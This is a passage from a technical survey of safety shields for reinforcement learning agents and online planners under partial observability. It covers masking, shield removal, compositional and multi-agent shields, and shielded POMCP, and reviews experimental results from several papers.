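Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, explain why training without a mask goes wrong. Suppose an action is invalid in every state the agent has visited so far. Each update lowers the action's score in those states, and because the network shares its parameters across states, the score also falls in states the agent has not reached yet. If the action is valid in a new state $s^*$, its probability there after $T$ updates is at most

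$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of actions and $K_T$ adds up the effects of all the updates. The proof assumes that the scores depend linearly on features of the state, and that the features of $s^*$ overlap with those of the visited states. In their example, an agent walks along a corridor to a staircase. By the time it arrives, it has almost stopped trying to descend. Penalties for dangerous actions could have the same effect. An agent that is usually punished for opening doors may stop opening them before it meets one that is safe.

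### Replacing an action after the agent has chosen it

When a post-shield replaces an action, the designer must decide what the agent should learn from. In the two-door problem with a risk threshold of 0.95, suppose the agent hears one sound from the left and proposes to open the right door. The shield makes it listen instead, which costs 1 point. The training record can take three forms:

- "Listened, −1" is what actually happened, but it gives the agent no reason to stop proposing the door.
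- "Opened the right door, −1" treats the shield as part of the environment. The agent learns that opening the door is as cheap as listening, which is true only while the shield is there.
- "Opened the right door, −11" adds a penalty of 10 for the rejected proposal. The agent learns to avoid it, but the designer has to choose the penalty.

*Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) chooses between the first and third forms with equal probability. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) also penalizes the agent whenever the shield corrects it.

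For continuous actions, a shield often replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, which is called projection. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes a drawback it calls action aliasing. If the speed limit near a wall is 2 metres per second, proposals of 3 and 30 both become 2 and earn the same reward, so the agent cannot learn from the reward that 3 was closer to being acceptable. One remedy is to add a training penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and safe actions. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that replacing unsafe actions with some other safe action performed better than masking or projection in a recent comparison.

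### Informing the agent and restricting it

A shield for a POMDP needs a state estimator to track the belief support. Carr and colleagues point out that a designer could instead give the support to the agent as an extra input, without using a shield. The agent would then no longer have to learn what to remember. For example, if a signal at the start of a run determines which action is right at the end, the support still reflects that signal when the agent needs it.

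But an estimator summarises the past without showing which actions could lead to harm. In Obstacle, the maze of traps from the earlier sections, Carr and colleagues gave an unshielded agent the observation, the support and the list of actions that the shield would have allowed. A shielded agent that received only the observation still did far better, so in this task enforcing the list helped much more than showing it to the agent.

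The shield and the estimator also work well together. In Obstacle, a shielded agent needed about 2,000 episodes to learn the task without the estimator, but learned it quickly with it.

### Violations in six grid tasks

Carr and colleagues trained agents on Rocks, Refuel, Evade, Avoid, Intercept and Obstacle, in versions with 37 to 5,976 states. They computed each shield in advance with the winning-region method of Junges and colleagues, which took 2 to 167 seconds, and applied it by masking. They used REINFORCE (a basic policy-gradient method), DQN, double DQN, PPO and a version of soft actor-critic with memory.

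The table gives the number of REINFORCE episodes, out of 5,000, that had a safety violation, averaged over the six tasks. An episode can have at most one violation. For the last two rows, Carr and colleagues kept the shield fully active for the first 1,000 episodes, then either switched it off or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
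|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, the agent violated the specification in 63% of episodes during training and about 20% after training. The zeros in the second row follow from the proof in the second section, because the shield's model contained every possible transition.

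### When a shield speeds up learning

The shielded agents also usually learned faster. In Obstacle, an agent that moves at random crashes after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, it cannot crash and reaches the exit after about 47 steps. The only large reward is at the exit, so the shielded agent learns from successes almost from the start, while the unshielded one learns mostly from crashes.

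Carr and colleagues explain the effect with an agent that can enter one of three regions. Region A has neither hazards nor a goal. Every path in region B leads to the goal. Region C also contains the goal but carries a small risk of disaster. An untrained agent chooses B in only a third of its episodes, and C may look better at first if its route to the goal is shorter. A shield for the reach-avoid specification blocks A and C, so every episode takes place in B.

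Hidden state makes such mistakes more likely. When Carr and colleagues let the agent see the true state, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy in all six tasks, even without a shield. Under partial observation, an unshielded DQN agent in Obstacle could not tell which of two columns it was in. It estimated the value of moving south at 784 points and west at 733, because south was a very good move from one column. It was in the other, and after two moves south it hit a trap and lost 1,000 points. In Avoid, the unshielded agent learned to stay in a corner out of the patrols' reach, which earned −100 points, while the best policy would have earned 991.

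In Evade, however, the shield made little difference. It seldom blocked anything, and when it did, the agent usually had another action that was just as good. Many of the blocked actions were very unlikely to cause a collision anyway. The goal was also hard to find. An agent moving at random reached it in about 1% of episodes without the shield and 8% with it. The shield keeps the goal reachable but does not guide the agent towards it, and training episodes end after a fixed number of steps.

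A shield can lower the reward. In Refuel, movement is unreliable, and the shield sends the rover back to refuel whenever it might run out of fuel, so the rover may need several attempts to reach the goal. When episodes were very short, an unshielded agent earned more reward by risking an empty tank, often reaching the goal in under 13 steps. This advantage disappeared with longer episodes.

### Removing the shield after training

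A designer may want to remove the shield after training because it blocks too many harmless actions, or because the agent is easier to verify on its own. This is safe only if the agent has learned to avoid the forbidden actions itself.

Masking alone gives the agent no reason to learn to avoid forbidden actions. Suppose an agent has four actions, one of them masked, and each starts with a score of 1. Training raises the score of one allowed action to 4 and leaves the others unchanged. If the mask is then removed, a softmax over the scores gives the forbidden action a probability of $1/(e^3+3)$, or about 4.3%. An agent that faces the same choice 20 times has a 59% chance of taking the forbidden action at least once. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the average score on the task fell from 40 to between 17 and 34, depending on the map.

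Carr and colleagues' results agree with this. After they suddenly removed the shield, the agent violated the specification in 47% of the remaining training episodes, not far below the 63% for an agent that never had a shield. The previously shielded agent had learned a good route to the goal but had no experience of the actions around it that the shield had blocked.

Removing the shield gradually worked much better than removing it suddenly. The agent occasionally took a forbidden action and experienced the result while the shield still blocked most others. This remaining protection partly explains why there were only 27 violations during training, but the agent also had only 5 afterwards, compared with 502 after sudden removal. It had learned to avoid most harm on these tasks. Where a single violation is unacceptable, this training would have to take place in a simulator. The counts also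 do not establish whether the agent stopped choosing forbidden actions, because in tasks such as Evade it could have taken many of them without a collision.

Zabounidis and colleagues train the agent to recognise forbidden actions without ever taking them. The network learns behind a mask that blocks these actions, and it also learns to predict the mask from the observation. With masking alone, the network's internal representations of states where an action was valid and states where it was not were similar, with a correlation of about 0.8. Adding the prediction task lowered this to about 0.4. When the network's own predictions replaced the true mask after training, the agent scored 43.2, compared with 43.9 with the true mask. These predictions can be wrong, so an agent that relies on them no longer has the shield's guarantee.

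### Building a shield from parts

In *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu limit the exponential growth in belief supports by dividing the model into parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid, and computing a sub-shield for each. An 8-by-8 version of Obstacle has 65 states, while each sub-shield's model has 37. This lowers the upper limit on the number of supports by a factor of $2^{28}$, or about 270 million.

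Each part includes the neighbouring states that the agent could enter in one step, which count as places where the run ends. If a part does not contain the goal, its substitute goal is to cross into a part that leads towards the actual goal. During a run, each sub-shield tracks only the possible states in its own part. The agent may take an action only if every sub-shield allows it.

The method is safe because every state the agent could enter next belongs to at least one part, and the sub-shield for that part blocks the action if the state is forbidden. The proof covers only avoidance. When the support extends over two quadrants, the two sub-shields may each allow some actions but none in common, so the agent could get stuck. This is the common policy issue from the second section.

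The table compares computing times, with a limit of 100,000 seconds.

| Task and grid width | States in the whole model | States per part | Single shield | Sub-shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 | 37 | 26 | 1 s | 2 s |
| Obstacle, 16 | 257 | 101 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| Obstacle, 20 | 401 | 145 | over the limit | 1,605 s |
| Refuel, 16 | 4,609 | 1,235 | over the limit | 860 s |
| Evade, 8 | 10,368 | 2,501 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
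| Intercept, 16 | 49,235 | 10,032 | over the limit | 4,601 s |

In each task, the largest model that Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu solve with sub-shields has about 1.6 to 5 times as many states as the largest they solve with a single shield, excluding one version of Evade whose full size they do not give. This gain, calculated from the state counts they list, is smaller than the two orders of magnitude in environment size that they describe.

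Agents behind sub-shields had no violations. They succeeded in 75% of runs during training, compared with 90% behind a single shield and 25% without one. After training, both kinds of shielded agent succeeded in 95% of runs and the unshielded agent in 40%. The violation counts for the unshielded agent are identical to those in the earlier study by Carr and colleagues, so they probably come from the same experiment and do not independently confirm its results.

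Dividing the model can also speed up training. When episodes could start in any part of the grid, the agent learned the task in about 2,000 episodes instead of 3,500.

### Several agents with different views

With several agents, whether an action is safe can depend on what the others do at the same moment. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example with two agents that each choose 0 or 1, where only the combination (1, 1) is unsafe. The agents could be two robots at a narrow doorway, with 0 for waiting and 1 for going through. A central shield that controls both robots allows the other three combinations. If each robot has its own shield and they cannot communicate, neither shield can let its robot go through unless it is certain that the other will wait. Two shields that assume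 nothing about each other therefore make both robots wait forever.

The shields can avoid this if their designer decides in advance which robot may go, but making that choice is harder when the robots see different things. Melcer and colleagues describe two agents that must choose the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, where only the first agent can tell the states apart. If the shields fix the first agent's action, the second has to adapt to a state it cannot identify. Fixing the second agent's action instead lets the first adapt, so every combination of actions the shields allow is safe.

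Melcer and colleagues build local shields as follows:

1. Compute a central shield, as if one controller saw the full state and chose every agent's action.
2. For each state, list the ways to give each agent its own set of actions so that every combination is one the central shield allows.
3. Choose one of these options for each state. After a given observation, an agent may take only the actions that the chosen options allow in every state that could have produced it.
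4. Check that every agent has at least one allowed action after every observation.

Choosing at random in step 3 often fails at step 4. Melcer and colleagues instead use a SAT solver to make the choices for all states together. They first outlined this method in an extended abstract, *Shield Decentralization for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (2024). The earlier method of Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022) required all agents to have the same safety-relevant information. No algorithm can solve the general problem in every case, so the new method sometimes reports failure even though suitable shields exist.

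Local shields were tested on pairs of robots crossing a grid. In one task, the robots saw each other only within two squares. Unshielded agents had about 113 violations per 100 episodes and averaged 5.6 points. Agents with local shields had no violations and scored 45 to 61 points. In another task, the robots saw only adjacent squares and had to move at every step, but each had a flashlight that revealed the area for one step and then had to recharge. Only the SAT method produced local shields for this task. On a 6-by-6 grid with the longest recharge time, agents scored −24 when their shields used only the current observation and 30 when the shields also used the previous one. Unshielded agents scored 84 but had 5.5 violations per 100 episodes.

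Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give local shields a longer memory. The designer writes a protocol for the whole group, and a program turns it into one local shield per agent. Each shield tracks every stage of the protocol that fits what its agent has seen and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. In an extreme example, two robots see nothing, so their observations never change and a memoryless shield would have to allow the same actions at every step. Yang and Yoshida instead write down a sequence of safe joint positions that takes both robots to their targets, and each local shield keeps track of the current step.

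The table shows results for robots that moved at random on a 4-by-4 grid with nine obstacles. The shields used the most permissive protocol that Yang and Yoshida tested.

| Robots | How far each can see | Shield | Collided | Got stuck | All reached their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | none | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
| 2 | 2 squares | local | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | 1 square | local | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
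| 2 | nothing | local | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | – | none | 96.9% | 0% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 2 squares | local | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 1 square | local | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |

The shields prevented every collision, but with less information they more often left the robots with no allowed action. A simpler protocol, which required only that the next state be safe, always allowed at least one action. But it mostly kept the robots where they were, and at most 5.5% of runs on this grid succeeded.

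Yang and Yoshida also trained agents on a 3-by-3 grid. An agent that trained behind the permissive shield did about as well as one that received the shield only after training, and neither had collisions. In a task this small, training behind the shield mainly prevented accidents during training and was not necessary for good performance later.

Adalat and colleagues let each local shield rely on guarantees from the others. In one of their tasks, two agents stand on plates that hold doors open while a third runs through to a goal. Without guarantees, the runner's shield must keep the runner out because a door could close at any time. If the other shields guarantee that their agents will stay on the plates, the runner's shield can let the runner through. Each guarantee may depend on the others, so an algorithm checks the whole set, called a contract, at once. The training algorithm then tries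 the verified contracts and favours those that earn the most reward, switching only between episodes so that the safety proof still holds.

A stricter contract can be better for training than the one that allows the most actions, because it can make coordination easier for the agents to learn. In three of six tasks, the safety requirement ruled out ordinary local shields. In the other three, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with ordinary local shields, and across all six they came close to agents under central control. The method assumes a fully observable state, as does *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which learns shields without a given model. Of the multi-agent methods described here, only those of Melcer and colleagues and of Yang and Yoshida produce shields for agents that each see a different part of the state.

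## Combining shields with online planning

A reinforcement learning agent learns its policy through training, whereas an online planner chooses one action at a time while the agent is running. Before each step, the planner uses a simulator of the environment to look ahead from the current belief. The agent carries out the best action found and receives an observation, and the planner starts again. Because it plans only from beliefs the agent reaches, it can handle problems far too large to compute a complete policy for. A shield can check the planner's final choice, and it can also check the actions the planner tries in simulation.

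### How POMCP chooses an action

Most of the shielded planners below build on partially observable Monte Carlo planning, or POMCP, which David Silver and Joel Veness introduced in 2010. POMCP represents the belief as a collection of sampled states, called particles. In the two-door problem, about 8,500 of 10,000 particles have the hazard on the left after one sound from the left.

The planner builds a tree in which each node stands for a possible history $h$. A node stores the number of visits $N(h)$, the average return $V(h)$ of the simulations that passed through it, and its own particles. Each simulation has four steps:

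1. Pick a random particle from the root, which stands for the actual history so far, and treat it as the true state.
2. Move down the tree. At each node, choose the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$V(ha) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(ha)}}.$$

The simulator then produces a new state, an observation and a reward, and the search adds the new state to the particles of the node for the resulting history. When the search reaches a history it has not explored, it adds branches for that history's actions and performs a rollout, continuing to a fixed depth with a simple rule such as choosing actions at random. Finally, it totals the rewards and updates the counts and averages along the path.

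The square-root term favours actions that the search has rarely tried, and the constant $c$ sets how strongly. After thousands of simulations, the agent takes the action with the highest average return at the root. The observation it then receives determines the next root.

### Limits on average cost and failure probability

Some planners limit harm without a shield. Cost-constrained POMCP (2018) assigns a cost to harmful events and tries to keep the average cost per run below a limit. According to *C-MCTS* (2023), the planner subtracts the cost, weighted by $\lambda$, from the reward and adjusts $\lambda$ after every simulation based on the cost estimate at the root of the search tree.

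Using one Lagrange multiplier (the weight on cost) for the whole tree can keep the search from exploring lower-cost actions. *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (2024) found this in a version of the two-door problem with costs, where the multiplier settled at a low value and the search explored only actions with high reward and high cost. When each node had its own multiplier, the search also explored listening before opening a door. The average cost fell from 0.66 to 0.30, and the average return fell from −4.8 to −16.2.

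Other planners limit the probability of failure. *ConstrainedZero* (2024), for example, estimates this probability with neural networks during the tree search.

Both kinds of limit still allow individual failures. Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný point out in *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* (2022) that a limit on expected fuel use does not stop an agent from running out between refuelling stops. Suppose a tank holds 10 units, and a journey takes 4 units half the time and 12 otherwise. The average is only 8, but the agent runs out on half its journeys. A strict shield would block the journey unless the agent could refuel on the way.

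### Pruning at the root or throughout the tree

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) combines POMCP with the winning regions described earlier. Its example is a robot on a 6-by-6 grid, where $g_{ij}$ is the cell in row $i$ and column $j$. Each move takes the robot one cell with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2. The robot starts at $g_{11}$ and earns 1,000 points for reaching $g_{66}$. It loses 1 point for each step and 5 for each collision. One obstacle is at $g_{15}$.

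The robot moves east once, and its noisy sensor reports $g_{13}$. The particles are now in $g_{12}$ and $g_{13}$. Another move east could take the robot from $g_{12}$ to $g_{13}$ or $g_{14}$, or from $g_{13}$ to $g_{14}$ or the obstacle at $g_{15}$, so the shield blocks the move.

The expected penalty for this move is too small to give plain POMCP much incentive to avoid it. If the sensor reading carried no information, the robot would be in $g_{13}$ with probability 0.2, and moving east would cause a collision with probability $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$. Each collision loses 5 points, so the expected loss would be 0.2 points, less than the penalty for one extra step. A larger collision penalty would make the unshielded planner take fewer risks, so its collision counts partly reflect this choice of rewards.

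Sheng and colleagues apply the shield in two ways:

- With root pruning, the shield checks each action at the root before the search starts. It simulates the action from every particle and removes it if the resulting states could fall outside the winning region. The search then runs as usual.
- With pruning throughout the tree, the shield checks every simulated step. If adding the new state to a node's particles gives a set outside the winning region, the shield removes the action that led there.

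If the shield prunes actions only at the root of the search tree, the search can rate an action highly because it leads to a shortcut that the shield will block a few steps later. The robot then heads for the shortcut and has to take a detour when the shield blocks it. With pruning throughout the tree, the search estimates each action's value from futures that the shield would allow, so the planner can account for the detour from the start.

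### Splitting the model

A central shield needs a winning region for the whole model, which may take too long to compute. Sheng and colleagues therefore also build factored shields, which combine winning regions for smaller parts of the model. They divide the example grid into four rooms. A run in a room's model ends when the robot leaves the room, as in the later *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability*.

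The algorithm first computes a winning region for the room with the goal. It then treats the winning cells just inside that room as goals for the neighbouring rooms, computes their winning regions, and updates further neighbours until nothing changes. The union of these regions is a valid winning region for the whole grid, because the robot can follow a safe path from room to room until it reaches the goal.

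A factored shield can reject safe positions if the only safe route crosses a boundary more than once. In a second grid, the robot is at $g_{14}$, just inside the second room, with obstacles at $g_{16}$ and $g_{24}$. Moving east could take it to $g_{16}$, and moving south would probably take it to $g_{24}$. It can safely go back west into the first room and retry until it moves two cells at once, from $g_{13}$ to $g_{15}$, skipping $g_{14}$. A central shield accepts $g_{14}$ because this eventually succeeds. The factored shield rejects $g_{14}$ because the second room alone offers no safe way forward. It then can't guarantee a route through the first room either, because a robot heading for $g_{15}$ may land on $g_{14}$.

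### Returns and search times

Sheng and colleagues tested all four combinations on versions of three tasks from the earlier sections: Obstacle, Refuel and Rocks, which they call Rocksample. The planner ran 40,000 simulations per step and started with 10,000 particles. Each result averages 10 runs. The two return figures for each shield are for root pruning and for pruning throughout the tree.

| Task and grid width | States | Return, no shield | Unsafe states per run, no shield | Return, central shield | Return, factored shield | Search time per step: no shield / factored shield throughout |
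|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 | 37 | 979 | 1.0 | 930 / 968 | 922 / 969 | 0.09 / 0.16 s |
| Obstacle, 8 | 65 | 972 | 2.0 | 977 / 980 | 963 / 980 | 0.14 / 0.21 s |
| Obstacle, 9 | 82 | 974 | 1.9 | 944 / 962 | 939 / 964 | 0.13 / 0.28 s |
| Refuel, 6 | 272 | 861 | 20.4 | 796 / 940 | 913 / 918 | 0.84 / 0.53 s |
| Refuel, 9 | 470 | 742 | 40.0 | −262 / 905 | −260 / 761 | 1.19 / 0.81 s |
| Refuel, 12 | 1,081 | −199 | 192.1 | over 1 hour | −248 / 934 | 1.54 / 0.62 s |
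| Rocksample, 6 | 4,157 | 1,001 | 0.7 | 493 / 1,021 | 841 / 1,062 | 0.16 / 0.32 s |
| Rocksample, 8 | about 37,000 | 1,013 | 0.5 | over 1 hour | 407 / 1,092 | 0.54 / 0.73 s |
| Rocksample, 9 | about 1.2 million | 1,008 | 1.9 | over 1 hour | −119 / 540 | 0.87 / 1.40 s |

No shielded run entered an unsafe state. The high counts for unshielded Refuel probably include the same accident many times, because a robot that runs out of fuel stays where it is and counts as unsafe again at every step. This would also explain a return close to −200.

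Pruning throughout the tree gave a higher return than root pruning in all 15 comparisons. In the two larger Refuel tasks, root pruning gave returns around −250, which implies that the robot almost never reached the goal. The robot stayed safe and could still reach the goal, but the planner kept choosing actions that did not take it there.

Computing the central shield exceeded the one-hour limit on three of the nine models. The factored shields could be computed for all nine, but in the largest Rocksample task the robot earned 540 points with the better one, compared with 1,008 without a shield. Since reaching the target is worth 1,000 points, the robot probably failed to reach it in several of the 10 runs. The results do not show whether the factored shield ruled out useful routes or the planner failed to find the routes that remained.

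Sheng and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that shielding adds "negligible overhead" to online planning. In the three Refuel tasks, the factored shield with pruning throughout the tree cut search time by 32 to 60%, because the planner did not explore the branches that the shield removed. In the other six tasks, searches with this shield took 1.35 to 2.15 times as long as searches without a shield. The largest increase was about half a second per step, which a slow-moving robot could tolerate but a fast one might not.

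These search times are for a fixed number of simulations. A robot that must act at fixed intervals would have to run fewer simulations when using a shield. In the largest Rocksample task, the shielded planner could complete only about 62% as many as the unshielded planner in the same time. The search times also exclude computing the winning regions beforehand, which took a few seconds in most cases that finished.

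### States that the particles miss

A strict shield is meant to check every possible state, but the shield of Sheng and colleagues checks only the states that appear among the particles. If a state has probability 0.0001, then 10,000 independent samples miss it with probability

$$(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37.$$

A shield that relies on a particle filter can allow a dangerous action if no particle represents the state that makes it dangerous. For a state with a probability of 1 in 10,000, reducing the chance of such a miss to 1% takes about 46,000 particles, and a state ten times rarer needs ten times as many.

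In the two-door problem, a strict shield with the exact belief support never allows the agent to open a door. A shield that checks 10,000 independent particles allows the right-hand door whenever none of them has the hazard on the right. After four sounds from the left and none from the right, it almost never allows that door. The probability that it does is about 18% after five such sounds and about 74% after six. The particle shield therefore acts as a threshold shield whose threshold depends on chance and the number of particles instead of on a risk the designer chose.

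POMCP's particles can be less reliable than independent samples. After each observation, the planner keeps only the particles from simulations that produced the same observation, so an unlikely observation may leave only a few. If no remaining particle represents a possible state, further simulations may not recover it. For example, the hazard behind the doors never moves, so once every particle has it on the left, no simulation can put it on the right. Many planners add new particles to reduce this problem.

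Nodes deeper in the tree have fewer particles. A node that the search has visited once has only one particle, so the shield checks that node as if the robot knew exactly where it was. The shield can then accept a plan that works only if the robot can distinguish states that look the same.

Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that particles may miss unsafe states, and they rely on a large particle set to prevent this. Their table reports no unsafe states in 300 shielded runs across 30 combinations of shield and model. If all these runs had the same failure rate, it could still be as high as about 1%, so the results don't rule out the rare failures that missing particles would cause.

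The exact belief support depends only on the history, so a planner can compute it separately and use particles only to estimate returns. Ajdarów and colleagues store the exact support in every node of the tree. The 2026 planner by Zhou and colleagues also recovers it from the simulated history. In this planner, a simulation earns a reward of 1 if it reaches a winning support. If the support is only partially winning, the simulation earns 1 only when its particle is in a part that the planner has already proved winning. This avoids counting a particle as successful when the agent would have needed to know the hidden state to succeed.

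### Rules learned from a planner's records

The belief's exact support does not help if every useful action carries some risk. In *Risk-aware shielding of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning policies*, Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2023) build shields that set limits on the belief's probabilities, extending the method of their 2021 paper, *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*.

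An expert writes a rule with gaps, such as "open the right door if the probability that the hazard is on the left is at least $x$". A solver then fills in $x$ from a record of the planner's past beliefs and actions. It looks for the value that explains the most recorded decisions, so it can tolerate mistakes in the record. The expert can also set requirements that the value must meet, such as $x > 0.9$.

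Before each search, the shield compares the current belief with the rules and removes the actions that violate them, but it keeps an action if the current belief is close enough to one of 1,000 sample beliefs that satisfy its rule. If no action passes, the planner uses a default action that the expert considers safe, such as listening. The shield prunes only at the root, because each POMCP simulation treats its particle as the true state.

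Mazzi and colleagues tested the method on deliberately weakened planners. In the two-door problem, they reduced the exploration constant $c$ from 110, the range of possible rewards, to 40. The planner then made the wrong choice in about 24% of decisions, and its average return fell from 3.7 to −4.2. From the planner's faulty records, the solver learned a rule with a probability threshold of 0.966 for opening a door. Using this rule as a shield brought the weakened planner's average return back to 3.7.

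With the leeway used in these tests, any threshold from about 0.94 to 0.970 gives the same shield, because the belief can be 0.85 or 0.970 but nothing in between. The expert's requirement of more than 0.9 would not have been enough by itself. With a threshold of 0.91, the leeway would let the agent open a door after a single sound.

The method was also tested on Rocksample with noisy rock sensors. The shield was a simple rule that blocked the robot from collecting a rock unless the rock was probably valuable. With the shield and 2,048 particles, the planner earned 10.25 points on average and took 2.4 seconds. Without the shield, it needed 4,096 particles and 4.1 seconds to earn about the same.

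In another task, a robot chooses its speed along a path whose segments may be clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed. At high speed, the collision probabilities are 2.8%, 11% and 25%, respectively. The learned rule allows high speed if the segment is clear with probability at least 0.910 *or* heavily obstructed with probability at most 0.011. With a slightly wrong value of $c$, the shield raised the average return from 18.0 to 22.7 and changed only 12 of about 3,500 decisions.

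Mazzi and colleagues intended this rule to keep the risk of collision below 5%, but the word "or" allows higher risks. If the robot is certain that a segment is lightly obstructed, the probability of heavy obstruction is zero, so the rule allows high speed, with a collision risk of 11%. The solver checked the limit only for a belief at the boundary of both conditions.

The leeway weakens the limits further. With the setting used in these tests, a rule that requires a probability of 0.966 also accepts beliefs down to about 0.90, so the risk can reach about 10% instead of 3.4%. This has no effect in the two-door problem, where such beliefs never occur, but it could matter in tasks where beliefs vary more finely. A designer who needs a firm limit would have to set the leeway to zero and check the rule against every belief it accepts.

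### Preventing an agent from running out of a resource

For agents with batteries or fuel tanks, Ajdarów and colleagues use a strict shield that stores, for each belief support and action, the lowest charge at which the agent may take that action. The shield therefore doesn't need a separate state for every charge level. In their model, the agent knows its charge, each action uses a whole number of units, and charging stations refill the battery completely.

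The calculation works backwards. Suppose an action uses 2 units and could lead to either of two situations, one where the agent needs at least 3 units and one where it needs at least 5. The agent must then have at least 7 units before it takes the action. If this requirement exceeds the battery's capacity, the shield always blocks the action.

An agent could stay safe by returning to the same charging station forever, even if it could never be sure of reaching the goal from there. To prevent this, the algorithm finds stations where the agent would be trapped and treats them as unable to charge the battery. An agent that relied on such a station would then run out of charge, so the thresholds prevent the agent from relying on it. Removing one station may turn another into a trap, so the algorithm repeats the search until it finds no more. It also checks that the goal is reachable from each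 possible state, which avoids the error with merged states described in the section on strict shields.

The resulting shield blocks only actions that could leave the agent trapped or out of resources. Ajdarów and colleagues applied it throughout the POMCP tree, including the rollouts and the final choice of action. They compared it with plain POMCP over 1,000 runs of each two-door task and 100 runs of each other task. Each pair of figures in the table lists the unshielded planner's result first.

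| Task | States | Unshielded runs that ran out | Runs that reached the goal | Planning time per decision | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two doors, accuracy 0.85 | 8 | 0.1% | 99.4% / 99.5% | 0.02 / 0.05 s | under 1 s |
| Two doors, accuracy 0.6 | 8 | 13.2% | 48.5% / 57.3% | 0.02 / 0.08 s | under 1 s |
| Underwater vehicle, 8 × 8 grid | 64 | 39% | 60% / 98% | 1.9 / 3.2 s | 11 s |
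| Underwater vehicle, 20 × 20 grid | 400 | 94% | 5% / 87% | 29 / 34 s | 494 s |
| Electric car in Manhattan | 22,434 | 1% | 56% / 50% | 13.4 / 13.0 s | 65 s |

In the two-door tasks, listening drains the battery, and the hazard may move while the agent recharges. No shielded run ran out of battery. The strict shield works here because safety only requires keeping the battery charged. The agent is still allowed to open the wrong door, which incurs a large penalty and ends the run in a state that counts as a goal.

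The underwater results may understate how well the unshielded planner can perform. An empty battery stopped it from reaching the goal but carried no extra penalty. A heavy penalty might have made it recharge more often, but would not have guaranteed that the battery never ran out.

In Manhattan, the unshielded car reached its destination more often. It took a fast route with a small risk of running out of battery, while the shield required a slower route. A 1% risk may be acceptable if an empty battery only means calling a tow truck.

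### Avoiding moving obstacles

The shields described so far depend on a fixed model, but pedestrians in a robot's path do not follow one. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) therefore computes a new shield at every step from predictions of where the pedestrians will go.

A neural network predicts each pedestrian's position one, two and three steps ahead. To set a margin for error, the method looks at the network's last 30 prediction errors for each of these distances in time. It uses the conformal ranking described earlier but adjusts the permitted error rate $\lambda$ as the robot moves:

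$$\lambda_t = \lambda_{t-1} + \alpha\,(\delta - m_{t-1}).$$

Here $\delta$ is the target error rate, $\alpha$ sets the speed of adjustment, and $m_{t-1}$ is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin (a miss) and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers $\lambda$, which tends to widen the margin, while a success raises $\lambda$ slightly.

In the worked example, $\delta = 0.05$, and the margins are 0.736 grid cells for one step ahead and 1.329 for two. The robot must stay at least 2 cells from the pedestrian. Suppose the robot moves east to (18, 5) and then considers moving north to (18, 7). The pedestrian's predicted position two steps ahead is (17.947, 9.743), about 2.74 cells from (18, 7). The shield requires $2 + 1.329 = 3.329$ cells, so it blocks the move north.

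To build the shield, the algorithm marks, for each predicted step, the cells that are too close to any pedestrian. It then works backwards from the third step, eliminating losing belief supports as it would for a strict shield. POMCP uses the shield to prune the first three steps of its search tree and searches without a shield beyond that.

Sheng and colleagues tested the method on recorded pedestrian movements from three locations, with a required distance of 0.5 cells. The table gives averages over 100 runs in the most crowded version of each. Distances and travel times are for the planner without a shield and with the full shield.

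| Data set and number of pedestrians | Share of time at a safe distance, no shield | The same, shield without error margins | The same, full shield | Closest approach per run, in cells | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH, 65 | 87.2% | 94.3% | 96.7% | 0.24 / 0.42 | 21.2 / 22.6 s |
| Hotel, 55 | 92.1% | 95.7% | 98.2% | 0.36 / 0.60 | 20.2 / 20.3 s |
| GC, 200 | 89.5% | 93.1% | 95.1% | 0.22 / 0.25 | 39.6 / 74.3 s |

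The full shield met the 95% target in all three cases, but the target applies to the share of time the robot spends at a safe distance, not the share of runs in which it always stays at one. In the GC data, the robot's closest approach averaged 0.25 cells, half the required distance, so it came too close at some point in many runs even though it kept a safe distance 95.1% of the time.

The mathematical guarantee is also much weaker over short periods. Averaged over $T$ steps, the probability that the margin covers the prediction error is at least

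$$1 - \delta - \frac{\lambda_0 + \alpha}{T\alpha},$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting value of $\lambda$. The tests used $\alpha = 0.0008$. If $\lambda_0$ is 0.05, the last term is about $63.5/T$. After 100 steps, the guaranteed average is only about 32%, and it takes some 6,350 steps to reach 94%.

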